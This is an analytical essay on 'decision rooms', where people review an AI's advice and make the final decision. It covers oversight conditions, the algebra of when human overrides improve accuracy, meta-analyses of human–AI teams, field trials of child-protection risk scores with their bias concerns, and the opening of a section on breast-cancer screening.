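# Decision rooms in which people and AI review the same facts and a human decides

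## What a decision room is and how to tell who is in control

A decision room is a physical or virtual setting in which people and an AI system examine the same record, and a person or group then makes the final decision, using the AI's output as advice. A child-protection team that reads a family's file alongside a computed risk score works in one. So do two radiologists who discuss a mammogram after software has marked it, and a judge who has both a defendant's history and a risk score.

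Organisations often cite the human's final say as the reason to trust a decision room. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework that came out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) observe that people often propose human oversight as a safeguard against the risks of AI but typically don't specify what it should consist of. A person can sign off on a decision without exercising any judgement, so a signature alone doesn't show whether the human changes the outcome, or whether any change is for the better.

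### The parts of the room

Every decision room has a shared record, which is the set of facts that both the people and the machine can inspect, such as a case file, a scan or a transcript. The machine produces an interpretation of that record, which may be a number, a mark on an image or a page of argument. The people usually also have exclusive information, meaning relevant facts that the machine never receives, such as what a caller said on the phone and how she sounded. Discussion follows, though a person working alone just thinks the case through. Somebody holds final authority, the formal right to settle the decision regardless of the machine's output.

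Gaube and colleagues give an example with most of these parts. Software analyses a CT scan of a patient's head, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding. A radiologist or emergency clinician reviews the flags, interprets the images and decides on treatment. The scan is the shared record, and the highlighted regions are the machine's reading. If the clinician has also examined the patient, that examination is exclusive information and may be her best way of noticing that the software is wrong. Without it, she can catch the software's mistakes only by interpreting the same images more accurately.

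The order of steps and the time allowed differ from room to room. Some procedures make people form their own view before they see the AI's, which researchers call cognitive forcing. Others show the AI's answer first.

In a decision room, nothing is decided until a human acts, as when a case waits for a judge's ruling, whereas an autonomous system such as a self-driving car keeps going unless its supervisor steps in. Gaube and colleagues' definition of oversight covers both situations. Their framework separates a task layer, where people and the AI system do the work, from an oversight layer, where others watch that work and step in. They put the clinician who reads the flagged scan in the task layer and the senior radiologist who audits diagnoses in the oversight layer, but they also count a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report for a single patient as a real-time overseer. In a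 decision room, the same person does the task and oversees it, while auditors and compliance officers work outside the room on aggregates and rules. In practice, a team that has to clear a long queue of recommendations, each ready to send with one click, is doing something close to monitoring.

### Where the name comes from

The term "decision room" is older than the kind of AI now used in one. It comes from 1980s research on group decision support systems, which DeSanctis and Gallupe (1987), in *A Foundation for the Study of Group Decision Support Systems*, defined as combinations of communication, computing and decision-support technologies that help a group formulate and solve unstructured problems. They classified these systems by the size of the group, the distance between its members and the task. According to Rausch (1991), in *The State of Group Support System Research Through a Survey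 of Papers*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, DeSanctis and Gallupe used "decision room" for the small group that meets face to face. Rausch also uses the term when he describes their 1985 model, so it may have appeared before 1987.

The typical room in Rausch's survey had a horseshoe-shaped table, a large projection screen and terminals for the members. The software tallied votes and ran decision models. DeSanctis and Gallupe sorted such features into three levels by how much they intervene in the group's work. Level 1 removes obstacles to communication, for instance by letting shy members submit ideas anonymously. Level 2 adds modelling techniques such as decision trees, and level 3 controls the pattern, timing or content of the discussion. Even the "automated counselor" at level 3 gave advice only about the rules of the meeting, not about the case.

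In *Reflections of Decision Support Pioneers*, Gray recalls building the first academic system of this kind at SMU in Texas in 1980–81, with $250,000 from the oil company ARCO. He traces the idea to 1951, when he was a research assistant studying which interceptors, from which bases, should meet an air attack on the United States. By 2007 he thought group decision support, under that name, had come and gone.

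Two related approaches lasted longer. Cameron Peterson and colleagues at Decision & Design Inc. started decision conferencing in the late 1970s. An impartial facilitator builds a formal model of the problem while the participants argue about it. Britain's Committee on Radioactive Waste Management used the method to recommend disposal options. Arizona State University's Decision Theater, a concept from 2005, surrounds up to 30 people with a 260-degree screen on which they can explore simulations of, say, water supply or the spread of a disease. In all these rooms, the computer mostly helped a group work with its own judgements. The newer rooms add an AI that makes its own assessment of the facts, which is sometimes better than the people's.

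### What control requires

Final authority is easy to identify by checking who signs the decision. A person has meaningful control when they have final authority and also the knowledge, time and freedom to use it, so that their judgement can change the outcome for good reasons.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, who started from the debate over autonomous weapons, proposed two conditions for meaningful human control in 2018. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. The tracing condition requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person, somewhere in the chain of design and use, who understands what the system can do and their own responsibility for its effects. If an official approves every recommendation unread, the decision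 still traces to her on paper because her name is on the file. But her approval fails the tracking condition, because nothing in the record could have led her to change the result. An official who overrides recommendations by tossing a coin also fails it, because she changes outcomes without responding to reasons.

Sterz and colleagues give four requirements that are easier to check against a particular workplace. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises their view that a person oversees effectively if and only if she meets all four. She has the means to intervene (causal power) and knows enough to recognise the risk and reduce it (epistemic access). She is in control of her own conduct, which rules out being exhausted or drunk (self-control), and she wants to do the job properly (fitting intentions).

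Workshops run by Faas and colleagues illustrate how a reviewer can lack one of these and still have the authority to decide. Participants were told that university regulations required a human to check an AI system's marking of student tests. They then had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, a little under 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. The time limit was set for the workshop and the group was small, so the results are weak evidence about real examiners. Still, anyone who assigns a human reviewer ought to calculate first how much time the reviewer will have for each case.

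Gaube and colleagues consider oversight effective if it makes harm rarer and less severe. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection means noticing inadequate output and deciding whether to override it. Synergy means rejecting wrong output and trusting good output well enough that people and machine together do better than either alone. A decision room needs at least error detection, because the machine nearly always produces an answer and rarely shows when it has failed. Gaube and colleagues also warn that poor design gives people responsibility for preventing harm without the agency to do it, and gives the organisation an illusion of human control.

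### A test for two options

These conditions describe what people need, but whether people use it has to be measured. In the simplest case, a little algebra shows what to measure.

Take a decision with two options, such as investigate or close the case, where one option is right. The machine gives wrong advice with probability *e*. The people override wrong advice with probability *d*, the catch rate, and correct advice with probability *f*, the false override rate. Since there are only two options, to reject one is to choose the other. An override therefore repairs wrong advice and spoils correct advice. The final decision is right if the machine was right and the people left it alone, or if the machine was wrong and they caught it:

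joint accuracy = (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) + *ed*

The machine alone is right with probability 1 − *e*. Subtract that, and the human contribution is *ed* − (1 − *e*)*f*, repairs minus spoiled answers. It is positive only if

*d*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

The right-hand side is the odds that the machine's advice is correct. The whole condition means that people improve on the machine only if more than half of their overrides are right.

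Suppose the AI errs in 10% of cases, and people catch half of its errors but also override 5% of its correct advice. In 1,000 cases, they correct 50 of its 100 errors and wrongly override 45 of its 900 correct recommendations. Joint accuracy is 90.5%, half a percentage point above the AI alone, and people have overridden 9.5% of the advice. If they had overridden the same share at random, accuracy would have dropped to 82.4%.

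With the machine's error rate still at 10%, all four rooms below override 9.5% of the advice, so an auditor who sees only the override rate cannot tell them apart.

| Pattern of overrides | Catch rate *d* | False override rate *f* | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only when the machine is wrong | 95% | 0% | 99.5% |
| The worked example | 50% | 5% | 90.5% |
| At random | 9.5% | 9.5% | 82.4% |
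| Only when the machine is right | 0% | 10.6% | 80.5% |

A report that staff "depart from the recommendation in one case in ten" is evidence only that they can depart from it.

The required ratio rises steeply as machines improve. At *e* = 0.10, *d*/*f* has to exceed 9; at *e* = 0.01, it has to exceed 99. With the better machine, people who catch half of the errors can override no more than about 0.5% of the correct advice without lowering overall accuracy. If they keep the habits of the worked example, with *d* at 50% and *f* at 5%, joint accuracy is 94.6%, where the machine alone would have reached 99%. These people are not guessing, since they are ten times as likely to override wrong advice as correct advice. Any ratio above 1 shows that their judgement carries some information, but they improve on the machine only if the ratio exceeds the machine's odds of being right. That leaves a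 wide range in which people have real insight but make the results worse by acting on it.

The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but they seldom are. Suppose the machine advises "no action", 1% of that advice misses a danger, and a missed danger does ten times the harm of a needless intervention. Then the ratio has to exceed 9.9 instead of 99, so the people in the last example, whose ratio is 10, do slightly more good than harm. Whoever sets up the room has to decide how much worse one error is than the other before judging whether the humans help.

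Several familiar terms correspond roughly to values of *d* and *f*. Rubber-stamping, or approving machine output without judging it, puts both at or near zero. Under-reliance, or discounting correct machine advice, shows up as a high *f*. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, including when it is wrong, lowers *d*. However, a low *d* does not prove automation bias, because the case may have been so hard that the same people would have got it wrong unaided. We can only distinguish the two if we know what they would have decided without the machine, which is one practical argument for having them write down a first opinion.

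The catch rate is also hard to measure precisely, because it is a share of the machine's errors and good machines make few. A system that errs in 1% of cases makes about ten errors in 1,000 cases. If staff catch five of them, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 20% and 80%. To get a firmer figure, an organisation has to wait a long time for more errors or plant some on purpose. It also has to know the right answer, which in many rooms nobody learns until much later, if ever.

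### What experiments found about people and machines together

The inequality compares the room with the machine alone. Complementarity is stricter because it requires human and machine together to do better than either alone. If the people in the worked example could reach 92% unaided, their 90.5% with the machine would beat the machine alone but would not meet the standard for complementarity.

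*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) did the most to upset the common expectation that humans and AI together would do better than either alone. "Many people would have assumed the combination would be quite a bit better," Thomas Malone said in MIT Sloan's account of the study. The researchers screened 5,126 papers and kept 74, with 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to report how the humans did alone, how the AI did alone and how they did together. The researchers pooled the 370 results using Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations.

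Combinations of people and AI did clearly better than humans alone (*g* = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was concentrated in tasks where people chose among fixed options (*g* = −0.27), which is what most decision rooms do. The effect was positive for tasks in which people created something (*g* = 0.19), though that interval includes zero. In more than 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much like in a decision room. But many of the experiments were unlike real decision rooms because they used crowdworkers or students as participants and stimuli that the researchers built for the purpose.

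The strongest pattern was that the combination beat both humans and AI where humans alone outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), while adding the human lowered accuracy where the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy (73%) for different tasks. People scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI on fake hotel reviews, and 81% alone and 90% with the AI on bird photographs. The proposed explanation, which is a hypothesis, is that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. It fits the algebra well. When an AI is right 73% of the time, *d*/*f* must exceed 2.7 for the human to improve on it. That threshold is not high, but people fell short of it in the review task, which had two options, and for every 100 reviews they changed four more answers from right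 to wrong than from wrong to right.

This suggests that a person's veto improves accuracy most when the AI performs worse than the person. That is a problem for anyone who wants a human in the room because the AI is so capable.

Explanations of the AI's advice and displays of its confidence, two features designers often add, made no significant difference on average. Showing confidence may still help if the AI tends to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (the 2025 paper on AI metacognitive sensitivity) describes a comparison of AI advisers that were all 66% accurate but differed in how well their confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. The better the separation, the more often people using that adviser beat both their own unaided score and the AI's. On the fitted line, an increase of 0.1 in the measure of separation was associated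 with a gain of about two percentage points in accuracy relative to the better of those two scores. In the terms used above, *e* stayed fixed while people got better at choosing which advice to reject.

It is unclear how far results from 2020–2023 apply now. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cautions that the experiments predate frontier language models and mostly involve classifier-style systems. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues no longer found an overall effect in either direction when they looked only at studies from 2022–23. The results also varied enormously between experiments, so the average predicts little about any single room. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) starts from the meta-analysis and argues that better combinations of people and AI depend on what people get to learn.

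The newest figures still do not support the old expectation. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated and self-updating meta-analysis from the same group, reports that combinations of humans and AI did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.53 across 1,955 results) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). That interval overlaps with the earlier one, so we can't safely conclude that performance has worsened. The second comparison also rests on a much smaller sample, because only 171 of the 1,955 results, about 9%, included a measurement of the AI working alone. The rest can show that the AI helps the person, but not whether the person improves on the AI, which is the harder claim to support in a decision room.

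### Why accuracy and control are different things

A room in which people have more control can be less accurate. If a machine's advice is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who approves all of it contributes nothing, and the room is 99% accurate. A reviewer who reads every file, catches half of the machine's errors and wrongly rejects 5% of its good advice has far more influence, and has reasons for each decision, but makes the room less accurate.

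A person who always agrees with the AI may still be in control. A doctor who accepts the software's reading fifty times in a row may have checked all fifty and found each one right. Whether she is in control depends on what she would have done if the software had been wrong, and cases where it was right don't show that.

The algebra also assumes that there is a right answer. A risk score may estimate well how likely a defendant is to commit another offence, but outcome data can't settle how much risk justifies keeping someone in jail. Gaube and colleagues include judgements about justice and fairness among the tasks of human overseers, and *e* has no clear meaning for those judgements. A person can have full control over such a judgement, or none, without any measurable change in accuracy.

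Some reasons for keeping a person in charge do not depend on accuracy. Faas and colleagues name two: accountability, and the preservation of human judgement in decisions that affect people's lives. Statutes add further requirements. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that where law or ethics forbids the machine to decide alone, it can be sensible to compare its help with humans working alone, and by that comparison the help looks good. These are respectable reasons, but they are separate from the fact that "the human will catch the mistakes", which is a claim about *d* and *f* that somebody has to measure. Where the machine is clearly the stronger party and the question has a right answer, the experiments so far suggest that a human veto tends to reduce accuracy somewhat. An organisation may decide to accept that loss, but it should then say what it expects to gain, and make sure that the person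 who will answer for the decision has the time and information to make it.

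## Child-protection teams that consult a risk score

Child-protection agencies in the United States respond to about four million calls a year reporting suspected abuse or neglect. The calls concern about a tenth of the country's children, and no agency has enough investigators to visit every family. Workers may leave a child in danger if they set a report aside, but a needless investigation puts a family through an intrusive visit and takes time that another child needed. Workers often have only minutes to decide, with little information beyond the caller's account and the family's record.

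Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, tested whether a computed risk score helps with this choice in one of Colorado's largest counties. They gave the county's screening teams a score for randomly chosen families and withheld it for the others. Unlike many of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, this one took place at work. About 170 professionals decided real cases, and the researchers used hospital records to follow what happened to the children afterwards.

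### One morning meeting

Most reports that reach the county's hotline wait until the next weekday morning, when three or four teams meet. Each team has about five social workers, led by at least one supervisor. Someone reads the account of the call aloud. One worker searches the family's records for earlier reports, contact with the criminal justice system and past investigators' findings, while another types the main points into a shared document. Then someone, usually the supervisor, opens the tool and reads out a score from 1 to 20 for each child. The tool displays the household's highest score most prominently.

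The team then discusses the report until everyone agrees on whether to send an investigator. About a quarter of these discussions last 15 minutes or more. The teams send an investigator in about 30% of cases, compared with a national average of about half. In the other cases, they may offer the family voluntary services or pass the report to the police. Often they do nothing further, and the family may never learn that anyone reported them.

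The score reflects the chance that the agency will remove the child to foster care within two years. That chance is below 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20. The percentages were on the screen, but the workers seem to have discussed only the 1–20 score. Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics built the model, a form of logistic regression, from roughly 500,000 records of children reported between 2010 and 2014. It has an AUC of 0.76, so if we pick one child who was later removed and one who was not, it ranks the removed child higher about 76% of the time.

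The model uses several hundred variables, but not race, ethnicity or disability. Most of its predictive power comes from the household's past involvement with child protection. Workers could look up nearly all of the data themselves, so the tool, which does not explain its scores, mainly saves them from adding up a long history in their heads.

The model does not use the current allegation, because the text of incoming calls never reaches the state servers it runs on. Only the workers can consider what the caller said, which often determines whether they investigate. State law requires them to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the child has no history. A child with a long history may score 20, but the team should not send an investigator if the caller describes nothing the law counts as abuse or neglect. In one set of redacted notes, three siblings had scores of 8, 2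 and 1. The team recorded no marks or bruises, concluded that the report did not meet the criteria, and offered the family voluntary help.

The workers hear the call before they see the score, so they can form their own view first. But they don't have to write that view down, so this is weaker than cognitive forcing, and nobody can tell from the notes whether the score changed a worker's mind about a particular family. The researchers had to learn the score's effect by comparing groups of families.

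### What happened to the children

The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals, the agency's word for reports. Grimon and Mills randomised by household, and a child who reappeared in a later report stayed in the same group. For families in the control group, the tool displayed no score and the team carried on as before. Workers knew about the trial and were free to ignore the tool. They wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where one was available.

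The main outcome was an index of harm drawn from hospital records across the state, starting 30 days after the first report. The index averages six counts for each child, after putting them on a common scale: high-priority admissions, injuries, emergency visits that better care might have prevented, visits linked to drugs or alcohol, visits with a diagnosis of maltreatment, and injuries from assault or self-harm. None of these proves maltreatment, but unusually high counts of several kinds for one child are a cause for concern.

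Children whose teams could see the score were 0.05 standard deviations lower on the index (p = 0.046). For comparison, children whom the agency removed to foster care during the trial were 0.46 standard deviations higher than the others. Injury admissions fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children. The 90% confidence interval for that drop is 0.3 to 6.5 admissions per 100 children (p = 0.068). An earlier version from January 2025 (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reported a 29% reduction in injuries and a change of 0.06 in the index.

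The largest effect was among the children who were harmed most. About 1.5% of the control group were in the worst 1% of the whole sample, compared with about 0.6% of the children whose teams had the score (p = 0.004), a difference of roughly 20 children. The tool cost about $280,000 over two years, which is cheap if even some of those 20 escaped serious maltreatment. The researchers had not registered this comparison in advance.

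There are other reasons for caution. All six components moved in the right direction, but none was statistically significant at the 5% level on its own. Grimon and Mills registered in advance which kinds of hospital visit they would count, but not how they would combine them. Most of the alternative combinations they tried gave similar results, but the weakest, a simple count of distinct visits, had a p-value of 0.100. The trial found no clear effect on removals or repeat reports. It was too small to support firm conclusions about removals, and the researchers regard repeat reports as a noisy measure of how a child is doing.

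A software error also disrupted the randomisation by overwriting some assignments in the first months, and the researchers dropped 238 children as a result. The repair then moved 80 children from the control group to the treatment group. Under the least favourable assumption about those 80, the effect on the index shrinks to 0.041 (p = 0.101). However, for 11% of the children in the treatment group, workers tried to see a score but the tool could not show one. Those children did about as well as the control group, as we would expect if seeing the score made the difference.

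Taken together, this is decent evidence that the score helped, and weak evidence about how much.

### How the score helped teams that did not follow it

The overall rate of investigation stayed the same, and the rate at each level of the score stayed about the same, so the result is not explained by teams investigating more of the high-scoring children. Even in the control group, children with high scores were about as likely to get a visit as children with low ones.

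Grimon and Mills give several reasons why a useful score might not change that pattern. The law ties investigations to what the caller alleges. Many high-scoring children already have open cases, and the agency had investigated 30% of those with the top score within the previous year, so another visit might add little. More generally, the score predicts the likelihood of a bad outcome, while the team has to judge whether a visit would help. A family with ten old reports that is now stable may score higher than a family whose situation worsened sharply last week.

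The teams did change which children they investigated within each level of the score. The evidence comes from the children they decided not to investigate, whose harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower in the group with scores, though the result is significant only at the 10% level. Random assignment made the two groups of families equally risky at the start, and investigations can't explain the difference because these children received none. Less harm among them would therefore mean that teams with scores were better at identifying which children were safe to leave.

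The drop of 0.06 among the 70% of children who were not investigated accounts for 0.042 of the overall drop of 0.05. The other 30%, who were investigated, therefore ended up no worse than their counterparts in the control group, even though the teams had picked riskier children. The investigation, or the help that followed it, presumably made up the difference. Investigators found existing injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen a score, compared with 6% when it had not. The investigators did not receive the score themselves, so a high number is unlikely to have made them look harder.

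Notes from the meetings suggest that the score may have changed what teams discussed. With the score available, teams were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody (p = 0.059) and 4.3 points more likely to use words about timing, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate" (p = 0.039). Grimon and Mills think that the score summarised the past, so workers could ask how the current call fitted into it and who else lived in the home. This is plausible, but the changes are small. Teams already used such words in about 60% of the notes, and a model that predicted from the notes whether a team had the tool reached an AUC of only about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance.

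The improvement was concentrated in complicated cases. Children did better if the team had a score when the notes contained a marker of uncertainty, such as "unclear" or a question mark, but the estimated effect was zero when the notes had no such marker. The same pattern appeared for long discussions and for children with a recent hospital visit. This fits the idea that the tool spared people effort when they had the most to think about. Grimon and Mills acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the particular score from that of a prompt to consider family history, since any number on the screen might have contributed to the improvement.

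The trial can't show whether teams used the score better than a lone worker would have, because every family went to a team. Deciding as a group may also have helped, since the members have to agree and one worker who thinks the score is misleading can hold up the decision until the others have heard why. Most teams had four to six members. The estimated benefit was somewhat larger in bigger teams, but the difference could easily be chance. Some disparities between groups of children narrowed more when larger teams used the tool, but the trial didn't randomize team size. Laboratory studies have compared groups and individuals more directly.

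### Whether the algorithm would have done better alone

In the trial, teams with the score did better than teams without it. Complementarity also requires that teams with the score do better than the score alone, which the trial didn't test. The law would not have allowed such a test, because it requires investigating some low-scoring reports and forbids investigating some high-scoring ones. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what the result would have been.

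They imagined a rule that investigates the 30% of children with the highest scores and applied it to the control group. That produces four kinds of case.

| | The rule would investigate | The rule would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| **The team investigated** | Use the harm that actually followed | Assume the child would have done just as well without a visit |
| **The team did not investigate** | Take the harm that followed and subtract a guess at what a visit would have prevented | Use the harm that actually followed |

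The teams' decisions hardly varied with the score, so a rule based on it would have disagreed with them about roughly 42% of the children (30% of 70%, counted twice). The off-diagonal cells matter a great deal because they contain these children. The assumption in the top right favors the algorithm because it treats every visit the team made against the score as useless. For the bottom left, the researchers tried a range of guesses, applying each one equally to every child, but never let a child's harm drop below zero hospital visits.

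Teams with the tool still did slightly better than this favourable version of the algorithm, as long as a visit is assumed to lower the harm index by less than one standard deviation. With larger assumed effects, the two did about equally well. One standard deviation would be a very large effect, about twice the gap between children in foster care and everyone else. The difference between the teams and the algorithm was not statistically clear for any assumed effect. Raising the assumed effect helps the algorithm less and less because 59% of the control children had no hospital visit in the follow-up, so they had no measured harm to prevent.

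The abstract's claim that the combination "would outperform algorithmic automation" is stronger than the estimates support, although matching a rule with so many advantages does count in the teams' favour. The rule is also a rather weak benchmark, because it uses no information about the current call and the score's developers never meant the score to decide anything.

Grimon and Mills also looked at a milder form of automation, in which the agency must investigate any child above a certain score. Among children with a score of 20 whom the teams did not investigate, average harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the mean in the control group, but only 0.1 above it when teams could see the score (p = 0.070 for the difference). Mandatory investigation would have found many children in trouble before the tool was introduced, but it would add less once workers could see the score and use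 it as they chose.

Grimon and Mills suspect that the tool succeeded partly because the workers knew exactly what the score left out, and so knew what they had to contribute. If so, a model that also used the account of the call might predict better but give the team less reason to think. The trial did not test such a model, and its better predictions might outweigh that loss.

### Two counties where the score had other effects

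*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a second randomised trial, with different findings about how people use these scores. The trial covered 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny saw the usual case records either with a risk score or alone. With the score, children at the highest predicted risk received more services and went into foster care more often, while little changed for children at lower risk. Fewer reports of maltreatment followed.

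Unlike the Colorado teams, the Northampton supervisors directed more intervention at the children with the highest scores. This may be because the two groups make different decisions. A Colorado team decides whether a report justifies a first visit, which is largely determined by law. A supervisor deciding how closely to look at a case probably has more freedom to act on a prediction.

The outcomes are also hard to compare. Grimon and Mills used hospital records because they are independent of the child-protection agency, and they saw no clear drop in repeat reports. Baron and colleagues did find fewer later reports, but some of that drop could be due to the placements themselves, since a child in foster care no longer lives in the home that people were calling about. Placement is also a far more serious intervention than a visit, so the score could have done more good or more damage than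 the Colorado tool, depending on whether the right children were placed.

In a third county, in the western United States, the effect was small and did not last. The county's software could display the score in morning screening sessions but not in the afternoon, which created an accidental experiment. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares the two sessions using about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023. With the score, teams investigated fewer low-risk reports and assigned more of the cases they took to a gentler type of assessment. They did not treat high-risk reports differently. The effects were strongest in the first months and faded as the teams settled into their routines. Vaithianathan led the development of the Colorado tool, so she has no obvious interest in finding that such a tool has little effect.

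That fading makes it harder to extrapolate from the Colorado results. The benefit there was similar across the first three quarters of the sample. The researchers found none for the last quarter, but they had followed those children for only a short time, which alone may explain the difference.

### When the score was wrong

None of these studies measures the catch rate, because nobody knows what the right decision would have been for each child. A computer fault in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, let researchers get closer. The county introduced its Family Screening Tool in August 2016 and later discovered that the tool had been showing some call workers the wrong scores. The main cause was database queries that returned zero instead of the correct count, which could leave part of a family's history out of the calculation. Researchers could later work out the correct scores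 and check whether workers had followed the wrong ones.

Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova first described the episode in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). They later reexamined it with better statistical methods in a longer paper of the same name. They found that decisions moved closer to the scores after the tool arrived, so workers were paying attention to it. But workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, and in particular they did not overlook families whose risk the tool had underestimated. They had no warning of the errors, but they had the information from the call and could open the same records that the faulty queries had misread.

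The workers did less well where the procedure made disagreement harder. If a child's predicted risk of placement was 18 or more, the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation. In these cases Fogliato and colleagues found a slight tendency towards automation bias, although workers still made appropriate overrides most of the time. Such a rule protects children from a careless dismissal when the score is right, but it also makes the correct decision harder when the score is too high.

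This is some of the best field evidence that people can catch a machine's mistakes. Workers departed from wrong scores more often than from correct ones, but that alone doesn't mean they improved on the machine. Fogliato and colleagues also note that the errors were often mild, and a score off by a point or two may not amount to wrong advice.

"Wrong" here means that the tool displayed a number that its formula would not have produced from the correct data. A correctly calculated score could still be a bad guide to whether the child was safe. A worker could notice the miscalculation by seeing four earlier reports on the screen and wondering why the score was so low. An error in what the model learned from past cases creates no such visible mismatch, and the people who review the score may share the assumptions that produced it.

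According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, which summarises the first of the two papers, a larger share of the families whom workers chose to investigate went on to receive services after the tool arrived. That suggests fewer wasted investigations, but it isn't independent proof because the agency itself decides who receives services.

### Biased records and measured disparities

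Critics of these tools worry most about the data the models learn from. A child's score depends on the family's past contact with public agencies, and poor families have more such contact. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a concern that Gerchick and colleagues raised in 2023, that use of public programmes reflects poverty more than danger to a child. A tool that counts it would then direct investigators to people because they are poor. The developers reply that using the extra information can be justified if it makes the predictions more accurate. The Allegheny tool has also reportedly faced legal scrutiny over its use of disability data.

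The target of the prediction can also be biased. A model that forecasts removal to foster care is forecasting the agency's own decisions. If caseworkers have been too quick to remove children from one kind of family, the model will give those families high scores and still be "accurate". *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) reports an audit of a Latin American country's national alert system, which used 280 variables on 3.9 million children. The model estimated how close a child was to a particular administrative intervention, but officials presented its output as the child's risk of vulnerability. Its headline AUC of 0.94 was also misleading, because almost all the children were never at risk and were easy to rank. At the threshold in use, the model missed about one in four of the children whom the authorities later separated from their families.

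Developers have made some changes in response to this sort of problem. Allegheny's first model predicted both removal and repeat reports. According to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), a review by the county's human services department, later versions stopped predicting repeat reports because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) describes research that found tools were using a family's cooperation with caseworkers to predict maltreatment, when they might have assessed whether the agency's help worked. Many researchers in that field now favour a different kind of tool, one that helps workers build on a family's strengths.

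In Colorado, higher scores among children in the control group were associated with more harm in hospital records, an outcome the agency does not control. This held across racial, ethnic and income groups. The finding counters the criticism that the model only reproduces the agency's habits, but it does not show that families with equal scores deserve equal suspicion.

In the control group, Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children all suffered more harm on average than other children, although the gap for Black children was estimated too imprecisely to be certain. The estimates suggest that access to the score narrowed all four gaps by more than half.

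| Group | Children in the sample | Estimated change in the harm gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black children | 170 | −62% | 0.546 |
| Hispanic children | 816 | −82% | 0.164 |
| Girls | 2,452 | −80% | 0.101 |
| Children in families on food stamps | 2,977 | −55% | 0.172 |

None of these changes is statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result for the four groups combined, but Grimon and Mills have since found that it came from an error in how a statistics command handled the variables. They now describe the reductions as suggestive. They also calculate that someone with no prior view of the effect could mostly rule out a worsening by ethnicity, sex or income, but not for Black children.

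I would be reluctant to tell a county, based on these results, that the tool will reduce racial disparities in who gets investigated. Among control children with below-median scores, Black children were 43 percentage points more likely than others to be investigated. The score reduced that gap by 40 points (p = 0.030). A low score may have made workers ask why they were about to visit this family and not a similar white one. But some of the groups behind this estimate had as few as 23 children. In the preregistered analysis, the corresponding estimate was 23 points with a standard error of 20, so the true effect could easily be zero.

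The comparison with the algorithm alone is more informative, because it requires only the children's scores and no guess about what a visit prevents. If the county had investigated the top 30%, it would have visited significantly more Hispanic and low-income families than the teams did without any tool. The critics are therefore right about what would happen if an agency relied on this score alone. Fogliato and colleagues found something similar in Allegheny County, where the workers' decisions produced much smaller disparities than the algorithm alone would have. Introducing the tool there did not change the size of the existing disparities.

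Elsewhere the findings conflict. Haim and Vaithianathan review studies in which racial gaps narrowed after an agency adopted a score, and others in which some counties began to investigate more low-income families. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the Northampton score widened racial disparities, which is especially informative because supervisors there acted on high scores. In Colorado, a biased score could do only limited harm as long as the teams' decisions hardly tracked it. A score's biases matter more when people follow it closely, so a county that wants its staff to rely on one has more reason to check who gets high scores.

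Families are poorly placed to help with that check, even though they know things about their own lives that aren't available to the workers or the model, and might notice a mistake in their records at once. The Associated Press reports that families and their lawyers in Allegheny County aren't allowed to know the scores, so a parent whose history the faulty queries had misreported could not have told anyone that the number was wrong.

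## Consensus meetings in breast-cancer screening

Colorado's child-protection teams heard the caller's account, which the model never received. Radiologists who screen for breast cancer have a much smaller information advantage over their software. They may know a woman's medical history, or that she mentioned a lump to the radiographer, but otherwise they and the AI have the same X-ray images. To improve on the software, they have to read those images better or be better at judging which readings to believe.

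The right answer is easier to find here than in child protection, but only for women who have a biopsy, which shows whether they have cancer. If the radiologists send a woman home, nobody checks whether they were right, and a cancer they missed may not be found until months or years later.

### Double reading and the meeting

In Sweden and Germany, two radiologists usually read each screening mammogram independently. If both mark it normal, the woman gets a negative result. If either flags something suspicious, the images go to a consensus meeting, where radiologists decide together whether to recall her. A recalled woman has further imaging, such as ultrasound, and a biopsy if the suspicion remains.

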